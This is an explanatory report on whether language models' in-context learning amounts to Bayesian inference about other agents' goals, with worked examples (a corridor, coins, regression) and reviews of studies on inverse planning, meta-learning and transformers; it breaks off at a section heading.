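# Can in-context learning implement Bayesian inference about other agents' intentions?

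## The question and the Bayesian calculation behind it

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. In-context learning is its ability to adapt to a task or a person from the material in its input, with no change to its weights, the numbers that training sets. The familiar case is a short list of examples. If a prompt pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then stops after "goodbye", the model will normally continue with "au revoir", although nothing in the prompt mentions translation. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue for a much wider use of the term. They count any case in which a model uses earlier observations in a sequence to improve its later predictions, provided it acquired the ability by training on many such sequences. This includes following an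 instruction, playing a role and extending a series of numbers.

A record of somebody's behaviour is also a sequence. The prompt might hold a player's moves in a game or one side of a negotiation, and the model has to predict what that person will do next. People usually make such predictions by working out what the other person wants and then asking what someone who wanted that would do. This takes what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to predict or explain behaviour. The question is whether a language model that adapts to a person in context does anything similar, and specifically whether it infers what the person wants through Bayesian inference, the standard mathematical account of how evidence should change an opinion.

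Philosophers distinguish between desires, goals and intentions. A desire may never lead to action, a goal is something an agent acts to bring about, and an intention adds commitment. In the planning theory of Bratman (1987), intentions are elements of partial plans that organise what a person does later. Most computational work leaves commitment out and infers a goal or a preference. This report uses "intention" in that looser sense, to mean the goal or preference that explains what somebody does.

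### Bayes' rule for a stranger

A stranger in an office corridor wants either tea or coffee. The corridor is a loop, so she can reach both machines by turning either way, but left is the shorter way to the coffee and right is the shorter way to the tea. Before she moves, an observer who knows the building assigns a probability of 0.7 to her wanting tea and 0.3 to her wanting coffee. She then turns left, and the observer must infer which drink she wants.

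The observer's opening figures are the prior, the probability of each possible goal before anyone sees the behaviour. The observer also needs a likelihood, which is the probability of the observed behaviour if the person had a given goal: how often would a coffee drinker turn left here, and how often would a tea drinker? Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, the probability of each goal after the behaviour:

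P(goal | actions) = P(actions | goal) × P(goal) / P(actions)

The denominator is the same for every goal and only makes the probabilities add up to one, so most authors drop it and write that the posterior is proportional to (∝) the prior times the likelihood.

None of this explains where the observer gets the likelihood. No one has a table of how often coffee drinkers turn left at every junction, and a table for one building would be useless in another. An observer watching strangers in new places needs a general principle for working out the likelihood in each situation.

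### Planning in reverse

Cognitive scientists found a candidate in the assumption that people act more or less sensibly. Given a goal and a map, a planner can work out which actions serve the goal well. An observer can then run the planner backwards and ask which goal would have made the observed actions a sensible plan. This is inverse planning. Its best-known statement is by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, who had presented an earlier version in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005). For a series of actions, each taken in some state of the world, the rule becomes:

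P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × Πₜ P(actionₜ | stateₜ, goal)

The symbol Π means that the observer multiplies together the probabilities of the separate actions, so that each new step adds its own piece of evidence. The probability of a single action comes from a formula called the softmax:

P(action | state, goal) = exp(β × Q(action)) / Σ exp(β × Q(alternative))

Here Q is the value of an action given the goal, which in these models is minus the expected cost of reaching the goal by that route. The denominator sums over every action open to the person. The rationality parameter β (beta) measures how reliably the observer assumes the person chooses actions that serve her goal. At β = 0 she chooses at random, so her behaviour reveals nothing about her goal. When β is large she takes the lowest-cost route almost every time, so a single detour is strong evidence that she is going somewhere else.

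The softmax is a convenient but fairly narrow assumption about human error. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which describes a system that infers goals from written descriptions of behaviour, uses the same formula and acknowledges that it covers only non-systematic departures from the best action. Random noise poorly describes a person who always underestimates how long a walk will take, because her errors all go in the same direction. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2021) adds two further kinds of error to the model, confusing a goal with a similar one and carrying out an unplanned action.

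The prior also includes assumptions about people's goals. In the NIPE system, goals close to a person have a higher prior probability. Baker and his co-authors compared priors in which an agent holds one goal throughout, can change goals along the way, or can visit a subgoal before the final one. If a woman stops in the street and runs back the way she came, she looks erratic to an observer whose prior allows only one fixed goal, but reasonable to one whose prior allows for changed minds or errands.

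### Tea or coffee

In the corridor example, turning left has a utility of −1 for the stranger if she wants coffee and −3 if she wants tea, and turning right has the reverse. With β = 1, a coffee drinker turns left with probability exp(−1) / (exp(−1) + exp(−3)) = 0.88, and a tea drinker does so with probability 0.12. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.3 × 0.88 = 0.264 for coffee and 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.084 for tea. After one left turn, the posterior probability that she wants coffee is therefore 0.264 / (0.264 + 0.084) = 0.76, up from a prior of 0.3.

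With β = 0.25, the observer expects a good deal of wandering. A coffee drinker now turns left with probability 0.62 and a tea drinker with probability 0.38, so the turn is weak evidence. The posterior for coffee only rises to 0.41, and the observer still considers tea more likely.

| β | P(left), if coffee | P(left), if tea | Posterior for coffee | Forecast of left at a second, identical junction |
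|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

So two observers can watch the same act, start from the same prior and apply Bayes' rule correctly, yet reach opposite conclusions because they differ about how reliably people act on their goals. The conclusion changes at a β of about 0.42. More evidence can bring the observers into agreement. If the stranger turns left again at a second junction like the first, the observer with β = 0.25 raises the probability of coffee to 0.54 and now favours it too. But that observer needed a value for β to begin with, and in general an observer cannot separate a person's goals from her mistakes using behaviour alone.

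The last column of the table gives the posterior predictive, which is the quantity a language model is most directly asked for. It is the forecast of the next observation averaged over the hypotheses, with each hypothesis weighted by its posterior probability. At β = 1 the calculation is 0.76 × 0.88 + 0.24 × 0.12, or 0.70. The observer never has to decide whether the stranger wants coffee or tea, because the forecast includes both possibilities.

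### How closely people fit the calculation

Baker and his co-authors tested the scheme on people with short animations of a dot, presented as an alien, moving through a maze toward a goal. In the first experiment, the animation stopped partway and 16 participants rated how likely each of three marked goals was. The predictions of the inverse-planning model that let goals change had a correlation of 0.97 with the average ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. The second experiment asked which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point on its path, and the same model's correlation was 0.95. In the third, 23 participants predicted the alien's route from a new starting point, and a model that allowed subgoals had a correlation of 0.96.

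Those figures are less decisive than they look, because the researchers also tested a crude rule that scored 0.96 in the first experiment and 0.91 in the second. Under this rule, the probable goal is whatever the dot last moved towards. The rule and the full calculation give nearly the same answer on most paths, but they differ on a few. On one such path, the dot has gone around a wall although a gap in the wall offered a shorter way to goal B, and its latest steps fit A and B equally well. Participants remembered the detour and rated A nearly twice as likely as B. Inverse planning also favoured A, while the crude rule rated the two about equally likely. In the third experiment, where participants had to carry a goal over to a new route, an extended version of the rule scored only 0.54.

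The experimenters also fitted β to the participants' answers. The best value was 2.0 in the first experiment, 0.5 in the second and 5.0 in the third. Baker and colleagues suggest that the low value may be partly due to the instructions, which told participants that scientists were "not sure how the aliens decide where to go". If so, one sentence of framing changed how much people inferred from the same movements. Because β was fitted, the high correlations support a fairly modest claim, that human judgements resemble inverse planning for some value of β, and leave open whether people assume the correct value.

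A later model allows the observed agent to have false beliefs. In one scenario from Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, a hungry student walks past a Korean food truck, looks round the corner of a building, sees a Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Observers conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be there, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene. The model reaches the same conclusion because it infers beliefs and desires together. Across 73 such scenarios, its correlation with human ratings was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. For a version in which the agent always knows where the trucks are, the correlation for beliefs was −0.02. A rule based on the student's movements did about as well as the full model on beliefs, at 0.77, but worse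 on desires, at 0.62.

Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations with Plan Predictability Bias*, found that people depart from perfect inverse planning when many different plans would reach the same goal. A model with an added preference for predictable plans matched their judgements better. People also use the posterior to decide whether to keep watching someone. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) had participants hunt for treasure in a maze, where they could take a small penalty to watch a better-informed player. A model inferred the other player's goal and used it to estimate the value of watching further. Its predictions correlated at 0.83 with how long people chose to watch. People watched slightly longer than the model did, and the researchers suggest this may be because they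 allowed for the other player's last move being a mistake.

### Three standards for "implement"

Researchers have not agreed on what a language model would have to do to count as implementing this inference. *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, describes "a ravine" between scientists and engineers over what constitutes theory of mind. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) attributes much of the disagreement to some researchers asking whether a model gives the answers that people give, while others ask whether it gets them by the same computation. The paper illustrates the difference with multiplication, since a lookup table can return the right product for every pair of numbers in it without multiplying them.

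Hu and her co-authors take human beings as the yardstick. For the Bayesian question the yardstick is the calculation itself, which people only approximate, and there are three standards that a model might meet:

1. The model's outputs match those of an ideal Bayesian observer, a program that computes the exact posterior from a stated prior and likelihood.
2. Researchers can find a posterior over goals inside the network, and changing that posterior changes the output as it should.
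3. One model of the agent serves both to predict what she will do and to explain what she has done.

Matching outputs is the easiest to test, and there are general reasons to expect some success, since training on prediction rewards forecasts that come close to the posterior predictive. But in the maze experiments, a crude rule correlated with human answers at 0.96, so a language model could score very well against an ideal observer while following something like that rule. Only cases where the rule and the ideal observer disagree would show this. A single answer also reveals very little about how the model reached it. A reported posterior of 0.41 for coffee fits both a prior of 0.3 with β = 0.25 and a prior of 0.087 with β = 1. A good test varies the prior and the evidence separately and checks that the answer changes by the right amount each time. Failures need equally careful interpretation,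 because a model that disagrees with one ideal observer may match another that started from a different prior.

To look for an internal posterior, researchers start by training a probe, a simple classifier or regression that reads a quantity from a network's internal activations. Suppose a probe recovers the figure 0.76 for coffee after the stranger's left turn. This is only weak evidence that the network uses that probability, because a network can contain information that doesn't affect its output. A stronger test is to alter the activations so that the probe reads 0.24, while leaving everything else alone. The forecast of a second left turn should then drop from 0.70 to 0.30. If the forecast didn't change, that would mean the probe had found information the network doesn't use to make it.

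Failure to find a posterior in a network is harder to interpret. Baker and colleagues stated explicitly that their 2017 model of human judgement describes what people compute and makes no claim about the steps. An observer might guess the student's beliefs, infer his desires from them, and then revise the guess, without ever holding all the possibilities in mind. A network might use its own method, with the relevant quantities spread across many of its parts in a form that no simple probe would detect.

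The requirement for a single model of the agent comes from the idea that theory of mind is literally a theory. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) define it as a unified causal account of how mental states produce behaviour, which can be used both to predict actions from mental states and to infer mental states from actions. They first ask the language model to predict a character's actions under every combination of beliefs, desires and circumstances in a small invented world. This gives them its forward model, which maps mental states to actions. They then apply Bayes' rule to those predictions and compare the result with the language model's answers to direct questions about what the character believes or wants.

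In the corridor example, a model might give a coffee drinker a 0.88 chance of turning left and a tea drinker a 0.12 chance, with a prior of 0.3 that the stranger wants coffee. If she turns left, Bayes' rule puts the probability that she wants coffee at 0.76. If the model answers 0.41 instead, its explanation of her action is inconsistent with its predictions. Muchovej and colleagues also apply a more lenient check, which drops Bayes' rule and requires only that the inferred state of mind, when fed back into the forward model, produce the action it was meant to explain. Neither check tests whether the model's assumptions about people are true. A model could assume that people reliably take the longest way to whatever they want and still pass, as long as it inferred from a left turn that the stranger wanted tea.

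## Why training on prediction can produce Bayesian inference

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. They score each prediction by its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.15 bits, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 3.3 bits. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss. Nobody programs Bayes' rule into the model, but there is a short argument that this training can lead to something like the corridor observer's calculation.

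### Two coins

Suppose a mint makes two kinds of coin in equal numbers. One kind lands heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. Each training sequence records the tosses of a single coin, but not which kind it is. A sequence begins with two heads, and the predictor has to forecast the third toss.

Suppose we have 10,000 sequences, half from each kind of coin. Among the 5,000 from heads-heavy coins, 3,200 begin with two heads, and 2,560 of those continue with a third. Among the other 5,000, 200 begin with two heads, and 40 of those continue with a third. So 3,400 sequences begin with two heads, and 2,600 of them, or 76.5%, continue with a third.

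Log loss rewards a predictor for giving exactly that figure. If heads follows in a share p of cases and the predictor forecasts q every time, its average loss is:

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), whose only solution is q = p. The predictor with the lowest loss therefore forecasts 0.765.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The prior is 0.5 for each coin, and the likelihood of two heads is 0.64 for the heads-heavy coin and 0.04 for the other. The posterior for the heads-heavy coin is 0.64/0.68, or 0.941, and the posterior predictive is 0.941 × 0.8 + 0.059 × 0.2 = 0.765. The two methods agree because heads-heavy coins produce 94.1% of the sequences that start with two heads. The frequencies in the data already reflect the Bayesian weighting, so the predictor only has to match them.

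Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, give the general version. A hidden variable θ has prior P(θ) and produces a sequence x with probability P(x | θ). The predictor gives the sequence a probability q(x) without ever seeing θ. Its expected loss is:

−Σ_θ P(θ) Σₓ P(x | θ) log q(x) = −Σₓ P(x) log q(x)

Here P(x) is the overall probability of the sequence, averaged over θ. The right-hand side equals the entropy of P, which no predictor can reduce, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P to q, a measure of how badly q approximates P. The divergence is zero only if q = P. A predictor that gives every whole sequence its correct probability must also give the correct probability for each next step:

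q(next | past) = P(past, next) / P(past) = Σ_θ P(θ | past) × P(next | θ, past)

This is the posterior predictive. The proof does not depend on the coin example, so θ could also be the topic of a document or the drink a stranger wants.

The same algebra limits the extra loss from not knowing θ. Since P(x) includes the term P(θ) × P(x | θ) for the true θ, the Bayesian predictor's total loss exceeds that of a predictor that uses the true θ from the start by at most −log₂ P(θ) bits, however long the sequence. This limit is one bit for the coins and about ten bits for a true hypothesis with a prior of one in a thousand.

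Bayesian prediction minimises expected loss, but the training pressure towards it can be weak. After two heads, a predictor that assumes the likelier coin is being tossed would forecast a 0.8 probability of heads, and its expected loss on the next toss would be only 0.005 bits above the minimum. Training penalises this shortcut so little that a network could keep using it for a long time.

### Conditions, and what a network has to store

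The proof describes the best possible predictor, and a real network matches it only under fairly demanding conditions. The network needs enough capacity to represent the optimal forecasts and enough memory to retain what matters about the past. Training has to find the minimum of the loss, which Ortega and his co-authors call "a very strong assumption". The test sequences also have to come from the same distribution as the training sequences. If someone tosses a two-headed coin, a predictor trained at the mint will raise its forecast towards 0.8 and stop there, because its training included no such coin. An ideal observer with the same prior would do the same. But the loss does not constrain the network's forecasts on sequences that never occur in training.

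Even a network that meets every condition need not store a posterior. Each head multiplies the odds on the heads-heavy coin by four and each tail divides them by four, so after any series of tosses the odds are 4 to the power of heads minus tails. A network could keep a running count of that difference and learn the forecast for each value: 0.5 for zero, 0.68 for one, 0.765 for two. Its forecasts would be perfectly Bayesian, although it would never apply Bayes' rule. This is called amortised inference, because training does the heavy computation once and the network then maps each history directly to a forecast. A probe could still recover the posterior from such a network, since the count determines it.

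The count is an example of a sufficient statistic, a summary of the past that keeps everything relevant to the forecast. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, which carries a memory state from one step to the next, on coins whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. The optimal forecast of heads is then (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), so an ideal program needs only the two counts. A two-dimensional plot of the network's memory states closely resembled the grid of counts that the theory predicts.

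They call this kind of training meta-learning, which means training a network across many tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one. Language models aren't given a list of separate tasks, but Ortega and his co-authors argue that meta-learning can also arise from one long stream of data. A predictor with finite memory must eventually return to an earlier memory state, and each return in effect begins a new sequence with a new hidden variable. They add that nobody controls what the system learns to adapt to in this case.

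*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, all with known optimal solutions. In a bandit task, the agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. After training, the networks' forecasts and winnings were almost indistinguishable from the optimum, and separate training runs converged on the same behaviour.

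The researchers also trained a second network to translate between the memory states of the trained network and those of the Bayesian program. They then checked whether the translated state led to the right output. Translating from the trained network to the Bayesian program worked well, but the reverse was less accurate, probably because the trained network keeps unnecessary details. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads lead to one state in the Bayesian program but may lead to two in the network. On many tasks, even an untrained network's states translated well. An untrained recurrent network tends to give every history its own state, so a good enough translator can recover almost anything from it. Similar states alone were therefore poor evidence, and only the outputs separated trained networks from untrained ones.

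### From coins to documents

A prompt made of worked examples doesn't look like an ordinary document. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) asked whether a language model trained only on ordinary documents would still infer the task from such a prompt. Their running example contains "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and the unfinished "Marie Curie was". Biographies usually go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and hardly ever from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi".

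In their model, each document comes from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token from each. A latent concept, such as "biography", sets the probabilities of the moves. Each document has a single concept, drawn from a prior, so a good predictor of later tokens has to infer the concept from earlier ones. A prompt consists of n short examples that share a concept, separated by a delimiter such as a line break.

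The main theorem concerns what happens as n grows. Compare a rival concept θ with the true concept θ*. After n examples, the rival's weight relative to the true concept is proportional to exp(n × r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r settles below zero, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially and the true concept takes over the forecast. Xie and his co-authors prove that this happens if every rival satisfies:

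Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delimiter

The left side adds up, token by token, how strongly one example favours the true concept over the rival. The right side is an upper limit on how much the unnatural joins between examples can mislead the predictor. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence per join. When the condition holds, the most likely answer under the training distribution becomes the correct answer to the prompt.

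If two concepts are too alike to meet the condition, the bound on the extra error is still roughly inversely proportional to the length of an example, because concepts that are hard to tell apart also give similar forecasts. This helps with prediction, but much less with identifying the true concept.

The theorem assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly and that training included the prompt's concept. It also assumes that the delimiter doesn't strongly favour any concept, that each example starts in a state that could plausibly follow a delimiter, and that no move between states is impossible under the true concept. So the theorem shows that an ideal Bayesian predictor would cope with strange prompts. Experiments are needed to show whether a real network comes close to that predictor.

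Xie and colleagues built GINC, a synthetic dataset of 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens generated from a mixture of five concepts. They used it to train recurrent networks and transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. Both learned in context and improved with more examples in the prompt and with longer ones. Extra examples didn't help when the training data contained only one concept or random moves between tokens, or when the prompts came from concepts outside the training mixture.

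Some results fit the theory less well. In one setting, transformers with 12 and 16 layers had the same loss on held-out documents, 1.33, but answered 81% and 85% of prompts correctly, respectively. In another experiment, accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points with the order of the same four examples. An observer who treated the examples as independent would ignore their order. The ideal predictor in this model treats the prompt as one continuous document, so it could be slightly sensitive to order, but there is no reason under the theory to expect swings that large.

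*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, published in 2025, extends the latent-concept account to large language models.

### Wind tunnels

The GINC experiments tested whether a network chose the right answer. A stricter test compares the network's whole forecast with the exact posterior predictive, in a setting where the network can't have memorised the answer. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) calls such settings "Bayesian wind tunnels".

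In one task, every sequence uses a new code that maps 20 symbols one-to-one onto 20 outputs. The network sees some of the pairs and has to predict the output for a new symbol. The correct prediction gives equal probability to every output that hasn't yet appeared. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, so training can cover only a tiny fraction of them, and a network can't succeed by memorizing them.

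The other main task uses a new hidden Markov model with five hidden states for each sequence. A header gives the network the probabilities of that process, and the network must update its forecast after every observation. The task is easier than inferring a goal in one respect, because the header provides the likelihood, whereas someone watching a stranger has to work out how goals lead to actions.

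The researchers measured error as the difference in entropy, or uncertainty, between the network's forecast and the exact one. They summarise this error as 0.001 to 0.0001 bits. In the detailed results, transformers with under three million parameters had an average error of 0.003 bits on the codes and 0.000075 bits on the hidden Markov models. Because two different forecasts can have the same entropy, the researchers also compared the full distributions. On new symbols in the code task, these differed by a total of 2.7 percentage points of probability, which is close but not exact.

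A feed-forward network of equal size did far worse, with errors of 1.85 and 0.40 bits. It received the same history all at once, but had no memory carried from step to step and no attention, which a transformer uses to look up relevant earlier tokens. The log-loss proof applies to every architecture, so the failure must come from what this network could represent or what training could find.

Agarwal and colleagues explain the differences using three operations. Accumulation adds up evidence about something fixed. Transport carries a belief forward while the hidden state changes. Binding retrieves an earlier item by its content. They tested binding by presenting a cue from earlier in the sequence and asking for its partner. They also ran an LSTM, a common recurrent network, and Mamba, a newer design whose memory updates depend on the input.

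| Network | Codes (accumulation), error in bits | Hidden Markov models (transport), error in bits | Recall (binding), accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feed-forward | 1.85 | 0.40 | at chance |

The transformer in this comparison had an error of 0.049, though it had about as many parameters as the one with an error of 0.000075 bits on hidden Markov models. Reaching such a low error evidently depends on the details of the set-up. All three operations would also be useful for watching a person. An observer needs accumulation when the person's goal is fixed and transport when she changes her mind halfway. Binding would help the observer recall what she did the last time she faced the same choice.

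Another experiment shows how little we can sometimes infer about a network's method from a good score. The researchers trained a transformer with attention switched off in its top two layers. At the training length of 20 steps, its error was only 0.0016 bits, so it would have appeared Bayesian, as would the full transformer. At 50 steps, its error was 1.79 bits, compared with 0.029 bits for the full transformer.

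*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) made the task harder by leaving the kind of rule uncertain. A function on 16 numbers might be a rotation, which adds the same amount to every number and starts again from zero after 15, or any one-to-one code. There are only 16 rotations but about 2 × 10¹³ codes, so a few input-output pairs that fit a rotation are strong evidence for one. If both kinds of rule start out equally likely, three such pairs raise the probability of a rotation to 0.995. A small transformer matched the ideal forecast to within 0.12 bits when the symbols were ordinary numbers.

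The experimenters then gave the symbols new meanings in every sequence and explained the meanings in a header. The error rose to 1.28 bits, and a network with more than 100 times as many parameters still had an error of 1.17 bits. A transformer trained only to decode the header was right every time, so reading the header wasn't the difficulty. Training never connected the decoding to the arithmetic. When the rule was a pairing, in which the partner of a number's partner is the number itself, the error was only 0.009 bits even with changing meanings. Recognising a pairing requires matching symbols but no arithmetic. The network failed on another rule, multiplying by one number and adding another, even with ordinary numbers, and making the network nine times larger didn't help.

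A network with enough capacity can therefore still fail to learn the calculation that separates the hypotheses. If telling two goals apart requires planning several moves ahead, the network has to learn to do that planning or an equivalent computation, and the log-loss argument doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Close to Bayesian, or exactly Bayesian?

*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test than closeness. It studied transformers trained to choose actions in bandit problems from a record of past choices and rewards. In theory, the best known of these, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, should act like Thompson sampling, which draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior and takes the best action under it.

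Any such sampler must treat two records alike if they have the same sufficient statistics. The researchers sorted past rewards into ascending order, or replaced them with others that had the same average for each machine, and checked whether the action probabilities changed. They also tested the martingale property, which requires a Bayesian's present forecast to equal the average of its possible future forecasts, weighted by their probabilities. In the coin example, the forecast after two heads is 0.765. A third head would raise it to 0.791 and a tail would lower it to 0.68. The weighted average is 0.765 × 0.791 + 0.235 × 0.68, which is 0.765 again. If the average were higher, the forecast would be expected to rise, so it should already have been higher.

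All the tests on sufficient statistics rejected the hypothesis that the transformers were Bayesian. So did all but two of the martingale tests, which the team ran on two variants that also predict rewards. Some of these networks still earned about as much reward as Thompson sampling. Redesigning the network to ignore the order of the record removed its sensitivity to sorting, but the other failures remained.

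This is good evidence against exact posterior sampling, but it doesn't show that the networks were far from it. With 5,000 samples per test, even a small systematic difference produces a tiny p-value, and a wind-tunnel transformer with an error of 0.003 bits might well fail too. Records with their rewards in ascending order also almost never occur in training, so training did little to correct the networks' errors on them. Rarity is a weaker explanation for the martingale failures, because in those tests the networks were continuing sequences with their own predictions.

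### The rival account: gradient descent

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Some researchers think a transformer does something similar while reading its prompt, using temporary quantities in its activations in place of weights. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists this and Bayesian inference as separate theoretical perspectives on in-context learning.

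The case rests mainly on linear regression. The prompt gives pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the task is to predict y for a new x. Start with a weight vector w of zero and take one gradient step on half the squared error, with a learning rate η. The new weight is w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for the new point is:

η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_new)

An attention layer without its usual softmax can calculate exactly what a linear model would predict after one step of gradient descent on the earlier examples. It compares the new input with each earlier input and adds up the earlier outputs in proportion to the match. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald et al., 2022) introduced this construction and found that the weights of trained networks matched it. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proved that, for suitable regression data, a single layer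 of this kind reaches its lowest loss when it implements one step of gradient descent.

In the Bayesian approach to the same problem, if the prior on the weights w is a normal distribution centred on zero and the noise is also normal, the posterior mean is the solution to ridge regression. Ridge regression minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights, which corresponds to the prior.

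Suppose there is only one weight, the prior and the noise both have variance 1, and the prompt contains the points (1, 2) and (2, 3). Ordinary least squares gives w = 8/5, or 1.6. The posterior mean is 8/(5 + 1), or 1.33, because the prior pulls the estimate towards zero. One gradient step from zero gives w = 8η, which is also 1.33 if the learning rate η is 1/6. For a new x of 3, the posterior mean and the gradient step both predict 4.

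The match is exact here because the learning rate suits these points. A trained layer has to use the same rate for every prompt, so in general one step only approximates the posterior mean, but repeated small steps on the ridge objective converge to it. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reviews the resulting hypothesis that transformers with more layers come closer to the Bayesian answer because they can take more steps.

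In linear regression, the two accounts are compatible, because Bayes' rule specifies the answer and gradient descent is one way to compute it. But a gradient step produces only a single estimate of w, while a posterior predictive also includes the uncertainty about w. In a regression version of their wind tunnel, Agarwal and colleagues tested whether a transformer captures this uncertainty. Its forecast, including the spread, was within 0.034 nats of the Bayesian one (a nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with a divergence of 0.22 nats for the feed-forward network.

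*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) describes a harder case, in which each prompt came from either a linear or a nonlinear family of functions. The transformer behaved like a Bayesian mixture of the two, and after three or four examples the gap between it and an ideal Bayesian predictor was almost zero. Gradient descent on a single linear model couldn't do that, although a more elaborate version might.

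### Goals as hidden variables

People write with a purpose, which affects what they write next. Andreas (2022) argues from this, in *Language Models as Agent Models*, that a model trained only on text can come to infer the writer's goals and beliefs. For example, a complaint meant to get a refund continues differently from one meant to warn other customers. A model that can distinguish the two predicts the text better and has a lower loss. The same holds for records of moves in a game or choices in a shop. In the log-loss argument, a goal is one possible θ.

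So if the training data contained many records like the one of the stranger in the corridor, the predictor with the lowest loss would behave as if it had inferred what each person wanted.

But the argument doesn't require θ to be a goal. Suppose turning left is the shorter way to the coffee machine in every recorded building. Then "wants coffee" and "tends to turn left" give the same forecasts, so a network that tracks the habit has the same loss as one that tracks the goal. Their forecasts differ only in a building where turning right is the shorter way to the coffee. There, after one left turn and with β = 1, a predictor that had inferred the goal would give another left turn a probability of 0.30, while one that tracked the habit would give it 0.70.

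That mistake adds about half a bit to the loss each time. If such buildings made up one record in a hundred, the average increase would be around 0.005 bits, about the same as from predicting with the likelier coin alone after two heads. Training might or might not remove so small an error. The more often the data show people with the same goal acting differently because their circumstances differ, the more a network can reduce its loss by tracking the goal.

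## How training data sets the prior

In the log-loss argument, the prior is the frequency of each hidden variable in the training data. If 30% of the recorded strangers wanted coffee, the best predictor starts with a 0.3 probability that a new stranger wants coffee. A goal that never occurs in the data has a prior of zero, and no evidence can raise it. A predictor trained on a fixed list of people would therefore have to treat every new person as someone on the list. Real networks can sometimes handle cases absent from their training data, and the clearest early demonstration came from linear regression.

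### A list of tasks or a general rule

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on sequences of up to 16 pairs (x, y). Each x had eight coordinates, and y was a weighted sum of them plus noise with a variance of 0.25. The eight weights defined the task. Before training, they drew M sets of weights from a normal distribution, and every training sequence used one of those M sets.

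They compared the network with two ideal estimators. The first has a prior that covers only the M training tasks, all equally likely. It predicts with a weighted average of them, in which task wᵢ has a weight proportional to:

exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ · xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the noise variance, and tasks that fit the examples badly get little weight. No predictor has a lower training loss than this one. The second estimator uses the whole normal distribution as its prior, which makes it ridge regression. It is the best possible predictor on new tasks.

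The two estimators can differ a lot. In the earlier example with a single weight, noise of variance 1 and the points (1, 2) and (2, 3), ridge regression gave 1.33. If the only training tasks had slopes of 1 and 3, the first estimator would give 1.04. If the true slope is 1.6, ridge regression approaches 1.6 as more examples arrive, while the first estimator puts more and more probability on a slope of 1.

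With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the first estimator, performing very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it began to depart from that estimator and outperform it on new tasks. Training on more sequences from the same tasks ought to push any network towards the first estimator. In the experiments, it did so only up to a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768). Above the threshold, extra training moved the network closer to ridge regression, even though the first estimator still had a lower training loss. At 2¹⁵ tasks, a network in the basic set-up was trained on each task about 3,900 times and still predicted as if any set of weights were possible.

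Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network was storing the list of tasks imprecisely. They blurred the first estimator's prior by replacing each task with a small cloud of similar ones, and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than the blurred estimator. The threshold rose only modestly with the size of the problem, to roughly 2¹⁵ tasks in 16 dimensions and 2¹⁶ in 32, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. The researchers concluded that Bayesian inference over the training tasks can't fully explain in-context learning.

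### Why a network would prefer the general rule

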